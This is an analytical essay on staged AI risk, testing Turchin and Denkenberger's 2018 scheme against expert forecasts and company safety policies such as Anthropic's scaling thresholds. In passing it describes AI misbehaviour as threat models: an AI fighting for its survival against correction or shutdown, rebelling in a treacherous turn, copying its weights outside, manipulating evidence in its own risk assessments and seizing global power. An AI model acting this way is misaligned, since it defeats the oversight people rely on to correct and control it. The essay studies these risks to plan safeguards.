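Turchin and Denkenberger use their order to predict that AI failures will be most probable and most serious between the first self-improving AI and the moment when one or more AIs gain global power. It is plausible that each month of that period is more dangerous than a month before or after it, but much less certain that the period contains most of the total danger.

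The difference depends on how long the period lasts. If the chance of catastrophe is *h* in each unit of time, the chance over *t* units is 1 − (1 − *h*)ᵗ. Some invented rates show the effect:

| Stage | Chance of catastrophe | Duration | Total chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow AI | 0.1% a year | 30 years | 3% |
| Young AI, slow takeoff | 5% a month | 6 months | 26% |
| Young AI, fast takeoff | 5% a month | 1 week | 1% |

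A stage's total danger depends as much on how long the stage lasts as on how dangerous each month of it is. A month with young AI is about 600 times as dangerous here as a month with narrow AI, but the narrow stage still contains more of the total danger if the young stage lasts only a week. The two totals are equal if the young stage lasts about 18 days.

Turchin and Denkenberger are inconsistent about how long the later steps of the young stage last. In their text, they write that these steps may take anywhere from weeks to years. But they also give human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2061, and in their grid they date the singleton to 2100, 39 years later. At a 5% risk per month, a catastrophe during those 39 years would be almost certain.

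Surveys from the same period give little support for a very short young stage. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) found that experts expected superintelligence less than 30 years after human-level AI. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), machine learning researchers gave a median 10% chance that AI would become vastly better than humans at everything within two years of overtaking them. Turchin and Denkenberger took their dates from the 2017 survey, but their baseline scenario relies on a rapid takeoff that most of its respondents thought unlikely.

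A constant monthly rate may also be the wrong model. Suppose the main danger is a 20% chance that the first AI to win has bad goals. The risk is then 20% whether the takeoff lasts a week or ten years. A longer takeoff might even be safer, because people would have more time to discover the bad goals and correct them. Whether a slow takeoff is more dangerous than a fast one therefore depends on whether the danger comes from repeated chances for something to go wrong or from a single fault that people could find.

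Turchin and Denkenberger's reason for predicting a later decline in risk is incomplete. They say a late halt is unlikely, but halting is only one of the dangers they list for mature AI. A paperclip maximizer might kill everyone after it had gained global power, and those deaths would belong to the mature stage. The prediction makes more sense if a catastrophe is dated from the moment nobody can prevent it. By that measure, the catastrophe happens when the paperclip maximizer gains global power, even if people survive for many years afterward.

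### The dates of 2018

Turchin and Denkenberger attached dates to some of the sub-stages, though they did not try to predict when each risk would arrive. They wrote that robotic brains could appear as early as 2024 and that human-level AI had a 50% chance of arriving by 2061, and they dated the singleton to 2100. They said they would use the survey by Grace and colleagues as their reference.

That survey collected responses from 352 researchers in 2016. It defined human-level AI strictly, as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined forecast gave this a 50% chance within 45 years, or by 2061. Forecasts differed widely depending on the question's wording and where respondents had studied. Other respondents estimated when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. Grace and colleagues describe the two questions as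 logically similar, but the second forecast was 122 years, or 2138. Respondents who had studied in Asia expected human-level AI in 30 years, compared with 74 for those who had studied in North America.

Turchin and Denkenberger also misreport an early date. They write that around 10% of researchers expected human-level AI as early as 2023, but the survey found that researchers on average gave it a 10% chance within nine years, or by about 2025. These claims differ because every researcher could give an event a 10% chance without any of them expecting it. Turchin and Denkenberger also don't explain their date of 2100 for the singleton, which matches neither of the survey's main forecasts.

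The predicted date for robotic brains was fairly accurate. By 2024, driverless taxis were carrying paying passengers in several cities and language models could hold a conversation, although no home robot combined such abilities well.

The survey's forecasts for mathematics were much less accurate. Respondents expected AI to match the best students in the Putnam competition in about 34 years (2050), and to routinely find and prove theorems worthy of top journals in about 43 years (2059). According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents at OpenAI solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, in September 2026. That is far beyond the Putnam standard but does not quite meet the later milestone, which also requires the AI to choose its own theorems and to do so routinely.

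Much more recent forecasts were also too cautious. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports a 2025 survey of experts on whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. One quarter of them put the chance at 81%, and another quarter put it at 30%. AI solved one in 2026, 14 years before the deadline, though one success doesn't prove that 30% was a bad estimate.

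Experts have since come to expect human-level AI sooner. The same review reports a median date of 2060 in a 2022 survey and 2047 in a 2023 survey, a shift of 13 years. The wording of the question made a larger difference. When the 2023 survey asked about the full automation of labour instead, the median was over 69 years later. Shah and colleagues, who work at one of the companies building such systems, find it plausible that powerful AI will exist by 2030.

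The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, predicts when a narrower milestone will arrive: the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had. Three months later, in the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028. Even specialists are therefore changing their dates by a year or more within months, and in both directions.

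The Automated Coder is closer to seed AI than to the survey's human-level AI. A company with one would have automated much of the work of improving AI, but the system might be unable to perform surgery or repair a roof. Turchin and Denkenberger dated seed AI to 2061 because they assumed it would be about as intelligent as human-level AI. That was probably their most important error about dates. AI needs only some human skills to help improve itself, so the young stage can begin long before AI is better than people at everything.

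The order of these two stages has held up better than the gap between them. The 2018 dates put 37 years between robotic brains and human-level AI. The leading AI companies reached the lower edge of the seed stage about two years after 2024. A planner who relied on both the order and the dates would have prepared for the right stage next, but the dates would have led them to start decades too late.

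### Planning for an early date

In an article on dangerous AI written at the end of 2018, Turchin argues that the median forecast is the wrong guide to safety. Engineers who want to keep a bridge safe need to know the earliest time it might collapse, because half of all collapses would happen before the median time. Similarly, if safety researchers aim to finish by the median date for dangerous AI, they have a 50% chance of being too late.

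Turchin suggests planning for the date by which the total probability of dangerous AI reaches 5%. He interprets the survey by Grace and colleagues to mean that the probability of human-level AI rises by about 1.25 percentage points a year over the first decades. Counting from 2018, the total reaches 5% in 2022, 10% in 2026 and 50% in 2058. Under this forecast, the deadline depends heavily on how much risk people will accept.

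One drawback of naming early dates is that they might encourage states to pursue AI. According to Turchin, reviewers recommended removing the dates from the 2019 version of the article for this reason. He restored them in 2021, when he judged that states were already committed to AI and others had published similar predictions. He acknowledged that some of the earliest predictions, for 2021 and 2022, had clearly failed by then. He now defined the earliest date as the point where the cumulative probability reaches 10%, and placed it before 2030.

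If an early date passes without the event, that is weak evidence against this method. An event with a 5% chance of happening by a certain year should fail to happen by then 19 times out of 20, so any one such forecast is hard to test. Choosing between a 5% and a 10% threshold is also a judgement about acceptable risk, which no survey of AI researchers can settle.

Another weakness of the argument is that Turchin assumes human-level AI is an existential risk as soon as it appears, though he admits it might take years to become a dangerous superintelligence. A seed AI that cooperates with its makers is not a catastrophe when it arrives, but an AI that helps people design weapons could be dangerous before it reaches human level. Each stage therefore needs its own early date, and the date for one stage may be too late for another.

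An early date is also not enough to decide which safeguards to build. Suppose a simple safeguard takes three years to develop and removes 10% of the risk, while a thorough one takes 15 years and removes 50%. Suppose also that dangerous AI has a 5% chance of arriving within three years and a 40% chance of arriving within 15. The simple safeguard has a 95% chance of being ready in time, so it removes 9.5% of the risk on average. The thorough one has only a 60% chance of being ready but removes 30% on average, so it is the better choice.

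If the chance of arrival within 15 years is 90% instead, the thorough safeguard removes only 5% on average and the simple one is better. The chance of arrival within three years is 5% in both cases, so planners need the whole range of forecasts, including later dates. Turchin partly recognizes this, warning that a rushed attempt to ban AI would probably fail and could damage slower work on alignment.

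Shah and colleagues base a research policy on a similar argument. They think powerful AI might arrive by 2030, so they want an "anytime" approach, with safeguards that developers can quickly add to the way they already train AI. Other approaches might offer stronger theoretical guarantees, but it is unclear whether they would be ready in time.

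## Matching safeguards to stages

A safeguard that is ready in time helps only if it works against the risks people face at that stage. Turchin and Denkenberger conclude that safety measures must be "customized for each AI development level", and that alignment will not solve the risks of narrow AI or early self-improving AI.

A safeguard interrupts the process that leads to a catastrophe, and that process differs by stage. To stop a biohacker from designing a virus, companies must control who can use their models. To stop an AI from rebelling, its makers need to confine and supervise it. Nobody could supervise a singleton, so people would depend on the goals it had when it took power. If it stopped working, they would depend more on food stores and hand-operated machinery than on its goals.

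The claim about narrow AI is sound, because an obedient model can serve an owner who wants to kill people. The claim about young AI depends on what "alignment" includes. If alignment means only giving the AI good final goals, Turchin and Denkenberger may be right, since they expect even a benevolent AI to fight for its survival. But developers could also try to train an AI to accept correction and shutdown. If they succeeded, this kind of alignment would reduce the risk directly, because the AI would have much less reason to rebel.

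### Measures that serve several stages

Different catastrophes can share a step, so one safeguard can help prevent more than one of them. A terrorist and an escaped AI would both need a laboratory to make a virus from a design, so companies that make DNA could hinder both by refusing dangerous orders. Developers can also protect a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. This keeps the model away from criminals and makes it harder for a rogue AI to copy itself onto outside computers. Monitoring can reveal both a user seeking help with a weapon and an AI tampering with its own records.

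Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a voluntary plan for managing catastrophic risks, supports this counter-argument. For AI that could help people make known biological weapons, Anthropic recommends restrictions that are hard to bypass and precautions against theft. For AI that could automate AI research, it recommends similar measures to a higher standard, along with stronger controls on employees and on the AI itself. Much of the difference is in the strength of the measures.

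A measure may still fail at a later stage if nobody strengthens it. For example, security that stops a criminal may not stop a state's intelligence service. Anthropic also expects that AI might eventually do much of the research behind its own risk assessments and could manipulate the evidence, which would weaken monitoring. Logs that an AI has checked can be poor evidence about that AI, even if they are good evidence about its users.

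Shared measures are most attractive when people don't know which stage is most dangerous. Suppose narrow AI carries a 4% risk of catastrophe and young AI an 8% risk. A measure that removes 30% of each risk lowers their sum by 3.6 percentage points. A measure that works only against young AI would have to remove 45% of that risk to match that. But if people rely on the shared measure alone and it fails, they lose protection at both stages.

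### Making one AI safe, or every AI

*Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* (Turchin, Denkenberger and Green, 2019) distinguishes local solutions, which make one particular AI safe, from global solutions, which ensure that no AI anywhere is dangerous. It points out that most proposed safety measures, such as alignment and confinement, are local. The article concerns AI at or above human level, but the distinction also applies to narrow AI. For example, one company can train its model to refuse requests about biological weapons while another company's model answers them.

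Suppose five developers each have an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a local safety method cuts a developer's chance to 1%. The total risk is 41% if nobody uses the method, 35% if one developer does, 13.5% if four do, and 5% if all five do. Adoption by one developer therefore reduces the total risk only slightly, and a single developer who doesn't use the method can account for most of the risk that remains.

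Turchin and colleagues divide global solutions into four groups, mainly by how many advanced AIs they would leave in the world:

- **No AI:** governments ban advanced AI or restrict something it needs, such as chip factories, of which there were about 200.
- **One AI:** the first powerful AI prevents anyone from building another.
- **Many AIs:** a network of AIs acts as a police force and stops any one of them from taking over.
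- **Humans inside AI:** people become part of the system, for example through brain implants or uploaded minds.

A developer needs a local solution before its own AI reaches the dangerous stage, but a global solution must be ready before any developer's AI reaches it. The fastest developer therefore sets the deadline for the global solution, which must then keep working until the slowest and least careful developer reaches the same stage.

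| Safeguard | Kind | What it needs to precede |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model to refuse harmful requests | Local | The release of a narrow AI that can help with weapons |
| Protecting a model from theft | Local | The model's first dangerous ability, because nobody can recall a stolen copy |
| Confining an AI and correcting its goals | Local | The treacherous turn |
| Banning or limiting self-improvement | Global | The first seed AI anywhere |
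| A police force of many AIs | Global | The first hidden AI, or any AI with a decisive lead |
| One AI that prevents all others | Global | The first dangerous rival AI |

Some global solutions could arrive too late. A superintelligence that prevented all others could not protect people from the risks of its own takeoff. Turchin and colleagues warn that a rival state might launch a nuclear strike to prevent its completion.

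Ben Goertzel's "AI Nanny" is meant to avoid this problem. It would be somewhat more intelligent than people and would use worldwide surveillance and a large force of robots to keep the planet under control while people worked on safety. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon objected that making the Nanny safe would require solving almost all the safety problems of a self-improving AI. Turchin and colleagues therefore consider weaker versions, including a surveillance network with little intelligence that only enforces a ban on self-improvement. Governments could build such a network before the first seed AI. But worldwide surveillance could support the kind of dictatorship Turchin and Denkenberger list among the risks of narrow AI.

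A ban has a different timing problem. Turchin and colleagues think governments might accept one only after a spectacular accident, for instance if a narrow AI virus crashed hundreds of aircraft into nuclear power plants. A disaster at the narrow stage could lead to a ban before the young stage. This is not a reliable plan, because the accident would have to be bad enough for governments to accept a ban, mild enough to leave them functioning, and early enough for the ban to work.

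Openness is the clearest example of a safeguard whose effect depends on the stage of development. If developers shared their methods, many AIs might reach self-improvement at the same time, and none would have a decisive lead. But at the narrow AI stage, sharing them could give biohackers the most capable models. Turchin and colleagues also report Bostrom's objection that openness could speed up dangerous research.

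Turchin and colleagues reject a ban on AI as unethical, because the world would lose AI's benefits, and as ineffective, because the pressure to build AI is too strong. They prefer local methods that could spread safely, such as selling AI safety as a service, much as companies sell antivirus software. Developers would have a selfish reason to buy it, since it would make their AIs obey them. But they admit that a buyer could also use it to align an AI with a dangerous goal, so the service would spread protection against rebellion much better than protection against misuse.

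### Capability thresholds in company policies

AI companies apply a similar idea when they set capability thresholds, which are abilities that require particular safeguards once a model has them. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the first version of Anthropic's policy, from 2023, matched capability levels with required safeguards called AI Safety Levels. Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The resemblance to the 2018 article does not show that Anthropic took the idea from it.

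The version in force since July 2026 has four thresholds. The last column of the table gives the closest stage in the 2018 scheme.

| Threshold | Ability or use that triggers it | Closest stage |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons | AI can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use them | Narrow AI |
| New chemical and biological weapons | AI can replace the rare experts that a well-funded team would otherwise need | Narrow AI |
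| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | People rely heavily on an AI that has sensitive access and some capacity for independent action and deception | Seed AI, before a possible treacherous turn |
| Automated research and development (R&D) | AI can replace top research teams or dramatically speed up their work | Seed AI |

Other companies have used the same structure. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework set "high" and "critical" thresholds for biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A model at the high level needed safeguards before release, and one at the critical level also needed them during development. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework set "critical capability levels" in areas including weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research.

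Anthropic has since weakened the link between threshold and safeguard. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still committed the company not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Since February 2026, the policy has separated what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not commit to following the recommendations unilaterally. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that paused could no longer do research on the most advanced models.

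This is the difference between local and global solutions. In the example with five developers, Anthropic is right that its caution would remove only a small part of the total risk. But if every developer used the same argument, as each of them could, the risk would stay at 41%.

Anthropic promises that if it has a clear lead with a model that crosses the automated R&D threshold, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. It also promises to match or exceed its close competitors' protection if all of them can make such arguments. These promises would help most if competitors made similar ones and could check each other's safeguards. If every company waited for strong evidence that the others were being careful before taking precautions itself, none would start.

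### One threshold from test to safeguard

The automated R&D threshold shows how difficult it can be to turn a test into a safeguard. A company can meet it in two ways. The first is to have models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is "dramatic acceleration", which requires all of the following:

- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and twice the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help.
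- Automation could plausibly explain a substantial part of the increase.
- If the trend continues, progress seems likely to accelerate further.

Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one. If computing power and better methods together make training nine times as effective in a normal year, doubling the rate makes it 81 times (9 × 9) as effective. Anthropic revised the threshold in July 2026 to exclude cases where AI helps a great deal but overall progress stays constant or slows. The company acknowledged that the threshold had been hard to define precisely.

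Measuring the speed-up was also hard. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic put it at less than a factor of two in its August risk report, but METR calculated that the figures in the private version implied 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. The range around METR's estimate, 1.3 to 3, is far too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2.

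On 10 November, Anthropic told US financial regulators that it had met the threshold. Zinner notes that Anthropic based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, and did not claim that its current models had met the threshold. A day earlier, its report on Claude Mythos 5.2 had concluded, with some uncertainty, that the model did not. The two statements are compatible because the first is about the pace of research and the second is about a single model.

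It is sensible to use a forecast because test results arrive after the research that produced them. If the rate of progress has doubled, a company that takes three months to notice has already made what used to be six months of progress. But outsiders cannot check a forecast they have not seen. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this evidence could help other developers move faster.

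At this threshold, Anthropic plans to take several steps:

- It will pursue ambitious research on protecting its models from the best-equipped attackers.
- It will keep logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by employees and AI systems.
- It will test the goals and habits of its models systematically.
- It will develop an internal team or system that finds ways around its safeguards better than the outsiders it pays to look for them.
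- It will publish the results in risk reports that outside experts review.

At least one of these safeguards was ready in time. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company completed its internal system for finding weaknesses on 6 October, about five weeks before it declared the automated R&D threshold met. Anthropic had compared the system with outside testers on the filters that block requests about biological weapons. The safeguard for the R&D threshold therefore also protected against misuse, which supports the case for shared measures.

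Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic went further on 30 November and paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. Anthropic's plan for this threshold does not include such a pause. Withholding a model keeps it from people who might misuse it, but the threshold mainly concerns AI that speeds up its own development, and a company can still use an unreleased model to speed up AI development.

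A limit on the pace of research would address that danger more directly. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) describes Anthropic's plan for policies on the pace of development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for laws with "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement. A law in one country would bind every developer there, but it would not be a global solution in the 2019 sense. Amodei also wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety, though he considers a complete halt to AI development neither feasible nor desirable.

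### Separate thresholds or one ladder

Turchin and Denkenberger place every AI in a single sequence of development stages and consider what could go wrong at each stage. Companies instead set a separate threshold for each dangerous ability. Separate thresholds suit AI systems with uneven skills, since a model that is excellent at biology but poor at AI research can trigger the safeguards against biological weapons without triggering those for self-improvement.

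Anthropic began with something close to a single scale of levels and gradually abandoned it. Its AI Safety Levels originally described both models and safeguards. In October 2024, it limited the term to safeguards so that it could match them to specific abilities. In March 2025, it stopped promising to define the tests for each level before reaching that level, because thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". It now considers fixed lists of safeguards for future levels too rigid. One company's experience is limited evidence, but it suggests that a single scale is too coarse for deciding which safeguards to use.

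The threshold for misaligned AI also depends on how much people rely on the AI and what it can access, so a company could cross the threshold just by giving an existing model more access. The 2018 scheme has no clear way to record such a change.

In practice, measuring abilities and imagining scenarios overlap. Anthropic chooses its thresholds by imagining how AI could cause a catastrophe, and it relied partly on a forecast when it declared the automated R&D threshold met. It also acknowledges that it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

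Imagining later stages mainly helps people prepare for dangers that no present model could cause. Thresholds are more likely to cover abilities that developers expect to test soon. Anthropic's early policy had a threshold for autonomous replication, in which an AI copies itself and survives without help. A hidden AI would need to do something close to this. In 2024, Anthropic turned the threshold into a checkpoint for further testing, after deciding that the abilities it originally had in mind did not require stronger safeguards. The current policy has no separate threshold for replication.

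### Breakdown, war and slow displacement

Anthropic's policy has no threshold for a breakdown of AI, a war between AIs or the slow displacement of people. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes the "fundamental destabilization of global systems", which could cover all three. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks set no thresholds for them either. These dangers are hard to detect by testing a single model, because they depend on how many people use AI, what they use it for and how different AIs interact.

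The threshold for misaligned AI comes closest to covering breakdown, because it applies to systems that people rely on heavily. But it concerns sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely, so it would not cover an ordinary software fault that shut down a power grid.

A threshold for breakdown could instead measure dependence, by comparing how long people's stores would last with how long repairs would take. Suppose a city has 20 days of stores and would need 50 days to restore manual control. It should not let one AI run more than 40% of the supply, because losing that share would use up the stores in 50 days. Governments or the service's operators would have to enforce this limit, because an AI developer may not know how much a city depends on its model.

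The closest match for war between AIs is automated R&D. Anthropic worries that rapid progress in areas such as weapons development could upset the balance of power between states. Its safeguards might stop one state from stealing another's AI, but they would not stop two states from fighting with AIs they built themselves. Preventing that would require agreements between the states, such as limits on which weapons an AI may control.

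Slow displacement is the hardest of the three to set a threshold for. Anthropic deals with concerns outside its catastrophic-risk policy partly through research on how AI affects society, but research does not oblige anyone to act. Governments could choose a limit for one of the measures that Kulveit and colleagues propose, such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and require a response when it is crossed. They would have to set the limit well before people lost control, while voters and workers still had enough influence to enforce it.
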